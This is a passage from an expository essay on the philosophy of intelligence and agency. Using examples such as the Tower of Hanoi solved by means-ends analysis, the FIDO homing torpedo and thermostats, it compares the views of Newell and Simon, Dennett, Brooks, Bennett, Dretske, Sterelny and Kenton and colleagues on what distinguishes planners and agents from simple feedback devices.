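3. It chooses an operator that would remove or reduce that difference.
4. If the rules allow the operator, the program applies it and goes back to the first step. If something is in the way, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. The program treats the subgoal as a new problem, solves it by the same four steps, and then returns to the operator it had chosen.

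Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis. The Tower of Hanoi shows how it works. In this version of the puzzle, three discs start in a stack on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and pegs B and C are empty. The player must move the stack to C one disc at a time, without putting a disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the rule fixes the order of discs on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 positions. The shortest solution takes seven moves. The player has two legal moves at the start and at most three after that, so there are at most 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 sequences of seven moves, and only one of them solves the puzzle.

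The program compares the start with the goal and finds all three discs on the wrong peg. The large disc is the hardest to move, so the program deals with it first and chooses the operator "move the large disc to C". The other two discs are on top of it. They can't go to C, because the large disc would then have to sit on them, so the subgoal is to get both of them onto B. The medium disc is the harder of the two to move, so the program chooses "move the medium disc to B" and finds the small disc in the way. The small disc can't go to B, where it would block the medium one, so the next subgoal is to put it on C. Nothing prevents this, so it becomes the program's first move.

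| Move | What it is for | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C | Discs not yet on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | large, medium, small | | | 3 |
| 1. Small to C | lets the medium disc move to B | large, medium | | small | 2 |
| 2. Medium to B | uncovers the large disc | large | medium | small | 2 |
| 3. Small to B | empties peg C | large | medium, small | | 3 |
| 4. Large to C | removes the hardest difference | | medium, small | large | 2 |
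| 5. Small to A | lets the medium disc move to C | small | medium | large | 2 |
| 6. Medium to C | removes the next difference | small | | large, medium | 1 |
| 7. Small to C | removes the last difference | | | large, medium, small | 0 |

The last column shows why a simple homing rule would fail here, much as it did at the wall. Suppose a device accepts only moves that reduce the number of discs not yet on C. It would make the first move and then stop, because no legal second move puts another disc on C. The third move of the solution takes the small disc back off C, leaving as many discs off C as at the start. The program makes this move because it serves the subgoal of clearing C for the large disc.

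The program reaches the solution without trying any other sequences, but a person told it to deal with the large disc first. If it dealt with the smallest disc first at every stage, it would take 13 moves instead of 7, because it would keep putting small discs in place and then having to move them out of the way. In *Intelligence by Design*, the computer scientist Bryson (2001) claims more generally that when resources are limited, a search is likely to succeed only if something has already biased it toward the right answer, and that in artificial agents this bias comes mainly from engineers.

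So whoever ranked the discs deserves part of the credit for the seven moves, but only part, because the ranking doesn't list the moves. With the same ranking, the program can get from any of the 27 positions to any other, solving 702 different problems, though not always by the shortest route. This is a counterexample to the claim that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. The program is still not a universal instrument in Descartes's sense, because a person has to describe the situations, operators and differences for every new kind of puzzle.

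### Ten million courses of action

A few operators can produce a huge number of courses of action. A program that can use any of 5 operators at each of 10 steps has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences. It stores only the operators and a procedure for combining them, so an eleventh step would raise the total to nearly 49 million without requiring the program to store anything more. This is why people who hold the problem-solving view often say that an intelligent system has a vast repertoire.

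The figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of the sequences lead to the same result. In the Tower of Hanoi, there are tens of thousands of ways to make ten moves, but all of them end in one of 27 positions. The same kind of calculation also makes the FIDO torpedo look more capable than it was. Over ten corrections, the version that could only steer hard left or hard right had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible courses, none of them stored. But it had no way to consider any course except the one it was on.

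The number of possible sequences also makes planning difficult. If each situation offers *B* choices and a solution is *D* steps away, there are *B* to the power *D* possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would get through all the ten-step sequences of five operators in about ten seconds. It would need three years to check the roughly 95 trillion twenty-step sequences. Newell and Simon thought the main task of intelligence was to prevent this explosion in the number of sequences. They wrote that intelligence for a system with limited resources "consists in making wise choices" about what to do next.

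A system can choose wisely only if the problem contains some pattern for it to use. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 codes, and if the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right, intelligence doesn't help. If each dial clicks at the right digit, someone who hears the clicks needs at most 30 tries. Newell and Simon's example is a simple equation such as 7*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 18. A program could try one number after another, but it does much better by comparing the equation with the form that a solution must have, which is *x* equal to a number. It subtracts the unwanted 2*x* from both sides, then subtracts the unwanted 3 and divides by the unwanted 5, which gives *x* = 3. At each stage the difference between the equation and that form determines one operation, so the search tree never branches.

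Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Some chess programs of the 1970s examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Masters rely heavily on recognising perhaps 50,000 patterns, each of which suggests suitable moves. Newell and Simon were wrong, however, to judge brute-force search an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. By their reasoning, though, Kasparov might have been the more intelligent player, since he won one game and drew three while examining a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue did.

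Comparing options is a poor test of intelligence because the more experts know, the fewer options they have to compare. Newell and Simon wrote that a system that knows enough "simply proceeds directly" to its goal. A torpedo in open water does the same. Under this test, a chess master who sees the right move at once would not count as intelligent, while a beginner who compares six bad moves would.

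Newell and Simon avoid this result by identifying intelligence with the ability to extract and use information about the structure of a problem. On their account, a task is a problem if it would take a lot of search without that information, even if a particular expert needs no search. This accounts better for expertise, but it no longer sharply separates problem-solving systems from homing devices. FIDO's steering also used information about the structure of its task, since the submarine was usually on the louder side. Newell and Simon would probably have accepted this, because they wrote that intelligence is not "an all-or-none matter".

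### Trying actions out beforehand

A beginner at chess can avoid the consequences of bad moves by rejecting them before touching a piece. The philosopher Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), arranged creatures into levels based on this advantage. Creatures at every level benefit from generating and testing options, but the tests take place in different settings. He called the scheme "outrageously oversimplified" and did not intend its levels to represent periods of evolutionary history.

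Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour is fixed at birth, are at the bottom. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and those with bad designs die. FIDO belongs here, although engineers did the selecting. They improved the design after losing a prototype to a fishing boat, but no torpedo learned anything. A simple vehicle that Dennett takes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg also belongs here. It has two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. The sensor nearer a lamp drives its motor faster, so the vehicle turns toward the lamp and either hits it or circles closely around it.

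Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. A Skinnerian torpedo that kept meeting the same wall could learn to turn right. But this learning works only if the early mistakes are not fatal. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions internally before trying them in the world. Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are the highest level. They borrow tools from other members of their culture, above all words, and use them to generate and test options that they could not have come up with alone.

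The internal test has to use information about the outside world, or it is no better than tossing a coin. But it doesn't have to copy the world. Dennett points out that pilots can learn which actions to avoid from a flight simulator, but they could also learn a good deal from a book. So the planner's map qualifies, even though it contains no water or noise.

Dennett's Popperian level is broader than problem solving as defined here. He includes a baby who has never fallen but refuses to crawl onto a safe sheet of glass over a drop, even when its mother beckons from the other side. He also includes a rat that avoids a food because it once vomited after eating something similar, although an injected drug caused the vomiting. In both cases the body's mistaken reaction rules out an action in advance, but neither animal has to compare one course of action with another. Each could be relying on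 a stored response, built in by natural selection in the baby's case and learned in the rat's.

Experiments on latent learning provide better evidence. Rats explored a maze that contained no food. When experimenters later put something the rats valued in the maze, those rats found it much more easily than rats new to the maze. They had learned about the layout before they had any goal to use it for, so rewards for reaching the food could not have taught it to them. This shows that a rat has information that would let it consider several routes and pick one before moving, but not that it does so.

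If internal testing is the mark of intelligence, even fairly simple animals qualify. Dennett thinks that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates use general information to sort their options before acting. He notes that Skinner's followers trained pigeons to do elaborate things but never proved that pigeons were not Popperian. If any animals are limited to blind trial and error, he expects them to be simple invertebrates.

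Demski distinguishes between selection and control, and a planner does both. In selection, a system can try many options, evaluate each one, and keep the best. In control, it gets a single run and has to correct its course as it goes. A torpedo and a planner both face a control problem in the water, but the planner's map lets it treat part of the problem as selection. It can simulate a torpedo going left, then right, and discard the worse route with very little effort.

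Once it sets off, the planner has only one run too. If a current pushes it sideways, it needs feedback to get back on course, and if the map shows a gap that someone has since closed, comparing more routes on the same map will not help. Selection therefore often takes place inside a control process. Selection can also produce a controller. Natural selection has produced animals that regulate their temperature, and engineers produced FIDO by trying out many circuits.

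Selection alone is therefore a poor criterion for intelligence. Evolution has selected among an enormous number of organisms, but few people would call it intelligent, and organisms die when its trials fail. The problem-solving view needs a narrower condition, that the system itself does the selecting before it acts.

### Loops inside loops

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram blurred the distinction between planning and feedback in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They proposed a basic unit of behaviour called the TOTE, short for test, operate, test, exit. Like a thermostat, a person tests whether the world is as it should be, acts to change it if it isn't, and repeats this until the test succeeds.

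Their best-known example is hammering a nail. The test is whether the nail's head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, the operation is to hammer. Hammering itself consists of two smaller units: the carpenter tests whether the hammer is raised and lifts it if it isn't, then tests whether it has come down and strikes if it hasn't. After each blow, the carpenter looks at the nail again. A longer plan, such as building a shed, has more levels of the same kind.

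The General Problem Solver fits this pattern too. It tests whether the large disc is on C, and if not, it starts an operation to move it there. That operation includes another test, for whether anything is in the way, and another operation to remove it. Every step reduces a difference, just as every movement of FIDO's rudder did. If planning consists entirely of feedback loops, it is hard to see why intelligence should begin with planning and not with the loops.

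Nesting can't be what separates problem solving from homing, because FIDO's loops were nested too. The loop that positioned the rudder ran inside the steering loop, which is about as much nesting as the carpenter needs to drive a nail. A defender of the problem-solving view can reply that engineers soldered both of FIDO's loops in place before launch, whereas the General Problem Solver creates a new goal when it reaches the small disc, works on it, and drops it when it is no longer needed. By this standard, a carpenter driving a nail in the usual way is only carrying out a plan, but one who looks for a heavy stone because the hammer broke is solving a problem.

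Another reply is that the carpenter tests the actual nail, while the program can run its tests on a description of the discs and complete all seven moves before anyone touches the puzzle. This would matter if a wrong move broke a disc. Testing the actual object has its own advantage. If someone had glued the medium disc to the large one, the problem would go undetected until someone tried the program's second move.

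These replies preserve a difference between FIDO and the program, but problem-solving programs still differ from one another in degree. To solve the three-disc puzzle, the program must keep track of three nested goals: moving the large disc, the medium disc that covers it and the small disc on top. A program that could track only two goals would solve the puzzle with two discs but fail with three. So Miller, Galanter and Pribram have shown that a planner can consist of the same kind of parts as a torpedo, but not that a torpedo plans.

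### Getting by without a planner

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a more radical objection in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), arguing that most of what people do day to day "is not problem-solving or planning" but routine activity in a changing but fairly harmless world. He declined to define intelligence precisely and treated it informally as the sort of thing that humans do nearly all the time. By that standard, walking through a crowd would be a better example of intelligence than solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

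His evidence came partly from the failures of robots with planners. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to work out a plan and then carried it out. Two later robots, Stanford's CART and Hilare in Toulouse, worked in much the same way. All three relied on large computers that they did not carry, and operated in surroundings that people had at least partly arranged for them and where almost nothing moved. Even so, they were extremely slow. In Shakey's experiments a "gremlin" sometimes secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. CART failed because shadows changed as the sun moved, causing errors in its estimate of its own position.

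Brooks and others built robots from simple circuits that linked sensing directly to action. Each circuit handled one part of the robot's behaviour, and the circuits produced seemingly intelligent behaviour by affecting one another and the world. Brooks held that a complete internal model of the world is impossible to obtain and that a robot can act competently without one.

This is strong evidence that much competent behaviour needs no planner. It is weaker evidence against planning itself, partly because Brooks reports that the early robots spent much of their computing time on perception and building their models, and relatively little on planning and acting. Their slowness therefore counts mainly against trying to model everything, and the planner at the wall needed to know only where the wall ended and where the target was.

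The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. A person who walks to work by the usual route may not plan anything for months, until one morning the bridge is closed and they have to think of another way across the river. Someone who says that intelligence begins with problem solving can accept that intelligent people don't solve problems all day. On this view, habits can be enough while conditions stay the same, and planning becomes useful when they change. Brooks could answer that a person at a closed bridge often follows the crowd, or tries the next street to see where it goes. That would be closer to what James's frog does than to planning, and it often works.

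Several of Brooks's contemporaries were trying a compromise, which was to put a planner on top of a reactive system. The reactive part would handle whatever needed a quick response, and the planner would handle the hard problems. Brooks thought these hybrids performed slightly better but only put off the planner's limitations a little longer. He was probably too pessimistic. A self-driving car needs a planner to work out its route on a map and fast feedback to stay in its lane.

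Bryson's MIT thesis offers a way to argue that Brooks's robots were solving problems after all. Bryson holds that all intelligence relies on search, including an agent's search for its next action. On this view, a robot whose circuits compete over whether to avoid a chair or approach a door is already doing a small search, made easy because its engineers chose the options beforehand. But the FIDO torpedo switched from keeping its depth to following noise when the noise was loud enough. If choosing between two built-in behaviours counts as search, FIDO searched too, and search can't be what separates it from a planner.

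## The view that the system must act on what it represents

Even if FIDO and the planner both search, only the planner searches a map. The map stands for the wall and the target, and the planner could use it for other journeys. Several philosophers have used this kind of difference to distinguish such systems. On their view, a system's behaviour must depend on something inside it that stands for how things are and what it wants. Neither its goal nor the number of its responses settles the matter. These philosophers mostly write about beliefs and mental representations and seldom use the word "intelligence", but they are trying to separate the same cases. Okasha thinks an inner representation of the goal is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common.

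Without further conditions, almost any system meets the requirement that it act on what it represents. A thermostat's dial represents the desired temperature and its metal strip represents the room's temperature, while FIDO's steering voltage represented the side the noise was on.

### One mechanism or many

The philosopher Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, starts from the everyday idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. Bennett denies that a thermostat works this way, although it may seem to close its switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it. The thermostat keeps the room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit because its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. That one physical rule covers everything the belief and the goal were supposed to explain, so neither is needed.

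Bennett therefore proposes a "unity condition", which says that explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals is legitimate only if it brings together cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. These episodes probably have no physical feature in common that sets them apart from behaviour unrelated to food. They belong together because each time the animal had evidence that some action would get it food. Grouping them this way also allows predictions, for example that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

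Bennett (1990) points out in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that a physiologist with nearly perfect knowledge of an animal's brain could make different predictions from someone who knows only what the animal thinks and wants. When a predator appears, the physiologist might foresee that the animal will run to a tree and make climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to save itself. The other person can foresee that the animal will do something to improve its chances, but perhaps not whether it will climb or lie still.

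FIDO fails the unity condition because all its rudder angles belong to one mechanism. Bennett treats inputs that differ only in a few adjustable quantities as one kind of input, and does the same for movements. Adding the wall-following rule would give FIDO two or three mechanisms, which is hardly better. Bennett thinks meeting the condition is a matter of degree, and that a goal that draws on thousands of mechanisms clearly meets it.

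The planner is harder to judge. It uses one program for every journey, and that program could count as a single mechanism. But maps can differ in a great many ways, and the planner's journeys may have nothing simpler in common than that each was the shortest route to the target. This suggests that the planner meets the condition, though the condition suits animals better than computers.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would fail the condition, however much it seemed to want them. Bennett replies that few people would insist that the creature is thinking if it makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. He imagines scientists finding that a simple link between a fly's position and a chameleon's tongue explains the chameleon's aim, and expects people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" A creature that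 makes one movement but relies on many different clues meets the condition.

Okasha gives a real example of this, the *Portia* spider, which makes detours round obstacles while hunting, even when it loses sight of its prey by doing so. It seems to study the route first. But according to the experiments he reports, the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its view. If so, it can get round an obstacle without a plan.

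Variety alone isn't enough either, because many mechanisms could serve one goal by coincidence. Bennett imagines a man who hates about forty cities, each for a separate reason. They happen to be all the cities he knows that have a certain system of government, but this doesn't help anyone predict whether he will hate the next such city he learns about. So Bennett adds that there must be a reason why the mechanisms occur together, which could be evolution, a designer or the animal's own ability to learn.

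### Light and crumpled shirts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor faced a related worry. If representations explain what people do, it is unclear why they shouldn't also explain what simpler things do, even paper clips. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, summarises Fodor's answer, from a 1986 paper on why paramecia (single-celled organisms) have no mental representations. Fodor distinguished creatures that respond only to properties that figure in laws of nature from those that also respond to other properties, such as being a crumpled shirt.

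The brightness of light figures in physical laws, so light can directly cause a cell such as a paramecium to move. Being a crumpled shirt does not figure in any physical law. A person who picks out a crumpled shirt has to detect colours and edges and infer from them what the object is. On Fodor's view, this requires representing the object as a crumpled shirt. FIDO is like the paramecium, since it responded to the loudness of sound. The T-5 also responded to loudness, since a circuit cannot directly detect that something is an enemy ship, and so a set of pipes could fool it.

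A vending machine seems to respond to money, which appears in no law of physics, but it really responds to size and weight, so a metal disc of the right size and weight also works. This is a problem for Fodor because someone could likewise say that a person really responds to patterns of light that crumpled shirts usually produce. To rule this out, Fodor would need to show that the person responds to shirts as such, and it is hard to see how to do that without already assuming that the person represents them. Silvers concludes that counterexamples leave Fodor's argument inconclusive. Fodor could say that shirts produce far too many different patterns for one lawful property to cover, but this is close to Bennett's condition.

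### What a rat learns from a light

Fred Dretske's version, in *Explaining Behavior*, depends on how an inner state came to control what the system does. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes its two ingredients, indication and function. Smoke indicates fire because there would be no smoke without fire. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because it indicates the temperature and a designer put it there to do so.

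An animal can acquire such a function by learning. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Before training, some state in the rat's brain indicates that the light is on but has no connection with pressing the bar. After training, that state causes the rat to press. It has gained this role because of what it indicates, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

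FIDO's voltage indicated which side the noise was on, and engineers gave the voltage that function, so on Dretske's account FIDO contained a representation. But the torpedo did not learn its response, so it did not meet his further requirement. A torpedo that learned from repeated trials to turn right at the wall would meet it.

One good reason to require more than representation is that, as Morgan (2018) argues in *Mindless accuracy*, states with content are common throughout nature. Even plants have them, since their internal clocks can be right or wrong about the time of day. But if the added requirement is learning, and engineers copied the trained torpedo's circuits into a new one, the two would behave identically, yet only the first would be acting on something like a belief. Dretske could accept this, because he wants to explain why a system has its habits, and the two torpedoes have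 theirs for different reasons. It would still be strange to call only one of them intelligent.

Stich objects that Dretske's two ingredients, correlation and function, don't determine what the rat's state represents. The switch that turns on the light also connects the bar to the food, so the state indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich sees no way to decide which of these the state has the function of indicating. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also argues that Dretske's combination fails, but thinks parts of the failure point toward a better theory.

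The requirement also admits more machines than it might seem to. A program can learn to label photographs from correctly labelled examples (supervised learning), or learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards (reinforcement learning). Butlin points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that both kinds of program meet Dretske's criteria, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because their training is sensitive to the consequences of their outputs, so they can exploit how an output affects the inputs they receive next.

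### Signals with one use and beliefs with many

When ants detect oleic acid, which a decaying corpse gives off, they carry the corpse out of the nest. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) describes the ant's inner state as both a report and a command. Nothing in the ant represents the corpse separately from the instruction to remove it. A person who finds a body might call a doctor or the police, or run away, and could still use the information in court a year later.

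The philosopher Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) gives an account of how animals could have evolved from the ant's condition to something like the person's. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) describes the stages. The simplest is a detection system, which links one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when its hair cells register a gust of air like the one a striking toad makes. A detection system takes few resources and works well where the cue is reliable, but other animals can exploit it. Fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and some predators produce the same sequence to lure and eat them. The escorts' noisemakers exploited the T-5 in a similar way.

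An animal can improve on this by using several cues. To distinguish their own eggs from those that cuckoos leave in their nests, reed warblers take account of an egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby. Sterelny calls this robust tracking. A torpedo that listened for a ship's noise and also checked for the echo of a hull might have ignored the pipes, but it could still have used the information only to steer toward the ship.

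The other improvement is response breadth, the capacity to respond in different ways to registering the same thing. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or become more alert, depending on the circumstances. When an animal has both robust tracking and response breadth, Sterelny credits it with decoupled representations. These keep track of something in the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". He regards humans' decoupled representations as belief-like.

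This account depends on how many different responses one piece of information can contribute to. Sterelny even writes, in a line the blog post quotes, that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". FIDO's infinite range of rudder angles doesn't help it, because the steering voltage could turn the torpedo only toward the noise. FIDO couldn't use the voltage to keep away from a dangerous ship, or to return later to where the submarine had been.

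A simple calculation shows the advantage of separating information from response. Suppose an animal knows 20 places and may want any of 10 things, each found in one place. If it stores a separate direction for every combination of where it is and what it wants, it needs 20 × 10 = 200 directions. It could instead store 10 facts about where things are and a map of how the places connect, then work out directions as needed. If its spring dries up and it finds another, it has to change only one fact, whereas an animal that stores separate directions may have to change 20.

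Sterelny thinks other animals created much of the need for models of the world. In the opening chapter of *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* (2001), he argues that Brooks and others who doubt that intelligent behaviour needs such models have relied on skewed examples. They concentrate on behaviour toward inanimate things, which don't try to mislead an animal as its predators and prey do.

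One difficulty is that an animal that seems to respond to one representation in many ways may really have several finer representations, each with its own fixed response. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, explains that the monkey might have one state for a distant eagle, another for an eagle in the middle distance and a third for an eagle about to strike. It would then resemble an ant with three signals. Sterelny replies that the monkey's representation of an eagle as such still has no single response attached. Papineau accepts this but prefers to test whether the same representation leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. An animal that sees a fruit tree may lie in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. Finer perception can't explain this difference if the animal perceives the same thing both times.

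FIDO fails Papineau's test because it had only one goal. Frogs may fail it too. They use separate visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities while sparing another. Even an animal that learns may fail, if it learns to press a lever whenever a bell rings, whether or not it is hungry. An animal that passed might respond to the same bell by pressing the lever when hungry and pulling a chain when thirsty. Experimenters can look for this sensitivity to current needs by making a reward worthless to an animal and watching whether the animal still works to get it.

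Some robot vacuum cleaners pass, however, because they use one map both to cover the floor and to find the charger when the battery runs low. Papineau defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, and a low-battery signal seems to qualify. The vacuum cleaner has something FIDO lacked, and a defender could accept it as a very limited case, with two wants where a monkey has dozens.

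*Decoupled Representation* raises another problem, that breadth and decoupling can occur separately. An animal could choose among many responses using only what it senses at that moment. Another could draw on years of memory to decide between two, as a judge does who reads a thousand pages of evidence and then answers "guilty" or "not guilty". The post suggests that Sterelny's point is about what usually happens, since decoupled representations are most useful to an animal with many options. That seems right, and it means a large repertoire is evidence of representation rather than the same thing.

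Researchers also disagree about which animals qualify. Sterelny suggested that decoupled representations might first have appeared when great apes began keeping track of one another's minds. Papineau argues that Sterelny's explanation of how rats learn commits him to including rats. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, goes much further, arguing that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, isn't belief-like and is found in multicellular animals generally. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this criticism in a thesis. The definition needs to be more precise before it can settle hard cases, because it's unclear whether it first applied to apes or to the earliest animals with nervous systems.

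Sterelny applies this to beliefs but not to wants. The parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so thirst is a fairly trustworthy signal, and a built-in ranking of thirst, hunger and fear can often decide what an animal does. He therefore thinks an animal could have belief-like states without representing its goals. Spurrett disagrees, partly because there are limits to how clear even signals inside the body can be, and partly because an animal that tracks the outside world would also benefit from tracking how much different outcomes are worth to it.

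### Reversing the heater

An animal's representations are difficult to inspect, so an experimental test would be useful. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation.

Their example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares, with cheese on one of the end squares. The mouse can head left or right, but sometimes slips and goes the opposite way. If it goes the way it intends with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

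| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.7** |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.7** |

In the bottom row, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so it should set off away from the cheese. A mouse that always headed for the more likely side would choose well in the first two rows and badly in the bottom one. The mouse must have a chance to discover the change in the ice, for example over repeated trials. If an experimenter secretly alters the ice for a single run, a wrong choice doesn't count against the mouse.

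The test is based on what a system would do if conditions were different, so it excludes lucky successes. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The room is at 17 degrees and the dial is set to 20, so the thermostat switches the unit on. The room gets colder and the unit stays on. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent because it can't detect the swap. But if its designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have made the switch work the other way. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination counts as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy stays fixed after training.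 Some trained programs can adapt, though. A chatbot can often adjust without retraining when someone tells it that a command now has the opposite effect.

FIDO is in the same position as the thermostat. If someone swapped the wires to its rudder, each correction would increase the error, perhaps from 40 degrees to 60, 90 and then 135, until the torpedo was heading away from the submarine. It would do this on every run, whereas its engineers would have swapped the wires back after the first. This partly supports Jonas, who said that the torpedo's purpose belonged to its makers. Kenton and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

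The planner adapts when someone closes one end of the wall and marks this on the map. If someone swapped its left and right controls, it would adapt only if its program could record the swap. A system's performance therefore depends on which consequences the experimenter changes.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson similarly proposed that an animal's action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive to the causal link between the action and its reward. Okasha thinks this is too strict, since an animal might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn causal links. The same objection applies to Kenton and colleagues' test. They could reply that an animal that fails on its own may pass when considered together with its evolutionary history. But this would weaken the test, because the thermostat also passes if its history is included.

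### A fixed animal and an adaptable thermostat

Each of these conditions seems to exclude some clever animals or admit some gadgets, and two invented cases show why. Bennett imagines animals with an enormous range of finely adjusted instincts and no ability to learn. They would cope with their surroundings so well that they would look intelligent, but a few changes in those surroundings would kill them. The other case is a thermostat with one extra circuit. Every morning it runs its unit for a minute, checks whether the room has become warmer or colder, and sets its switch accordingly.

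| Condition | Animal with rich, fixed instincts | Thermostat that tests its unit |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett: many mechanisms serving one goal | passes | fails, or barely passes |
| Fodor: response to properties outside physical laws | depends on the instincts | fails |
| Dretske: a role acquired by learning | fails | arguably passes |
| Sterelny: one representation, many responses | could pass | fails |
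| Kenton and colleagues: adapts to changed consequences | fails on its own | passes |

Bennett and Sterelny look for breadth, while Dretske and Kenton and colleagues look for the ability to revise a response. A system can have either without the other. Bennett says that his condition is only one requirement among several. Kenton and colleagues can reply that they are defining agents, and that an agent may be very stupid. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that neither condition is enough for intelligence.

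Bennett would bet that no animals like the ones he describes exist, because such complex behaviour is very unlikely to have evolved without some ability to learn evolving alongside it. If he is right, breadth and revision usually occur together in nature, and either would be a fairly good guide to which animals are intelligent. Machines can have revision without breadth, because an engineer can easily add the testing circuit to a thermostat and leave the rest of it as simple as before.

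## The view that the line lies in how we describe the system

The thermostat is a problem for every attempt to find a feature that intelligent systems have and gadgets lack. Dennett responds by accepting that thermostats have beliefs and goals. He holds that a system has them if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it did. Thermostats, torpedoes and people then all qualify to some extent, but differ in how much an observer gains by treating them this way.

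### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the observer then needs the physical stance.

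The third strategy is the intentional stance. The observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to find out. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. The planner at the wall has a target on the far side and a map on which the right-hand end of the wall is nearer, so an observer could predict, without having seen any of the program, that it will turn right.

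The same reasoning fails to predict FIDO's behavior, because a rational submarine hunter would not stay with its nose against a wall. An observer can correct the prediction by assuming that FIDO has a simpler goal, such as facing the noise. That assumption predicts FIDO's behavior no better than a one-sentence description of the rudder circuit does.

The intentional stance is much more useful for predicting more complicated systems. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so an observer who asks what the player wants can ignore most of the others. Dennett also applies the stance to clams, apple trees and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always "wants" the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

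Dennett himself raises an obvious objection to this generosity. The lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

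### A thermostat with three beliefs

The thermostat is harder to dismiss than the lectern because it does different things at different times. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he thinks these beliefs have little content because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Attached to other equipment, the same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

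Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, it becomes harder to attach the device to a water tank without changing how it works, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and about the particular room it is in. Dennett sees "no magic moment" at which it starts to have a real representation of the world. He thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, but so large that understanding the thermostat reveals very little about how people work.

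The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to credit a machine, even one as simple as a thermostat, with a belief when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Whether doing so is useful is a separate question, which depends on whether it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

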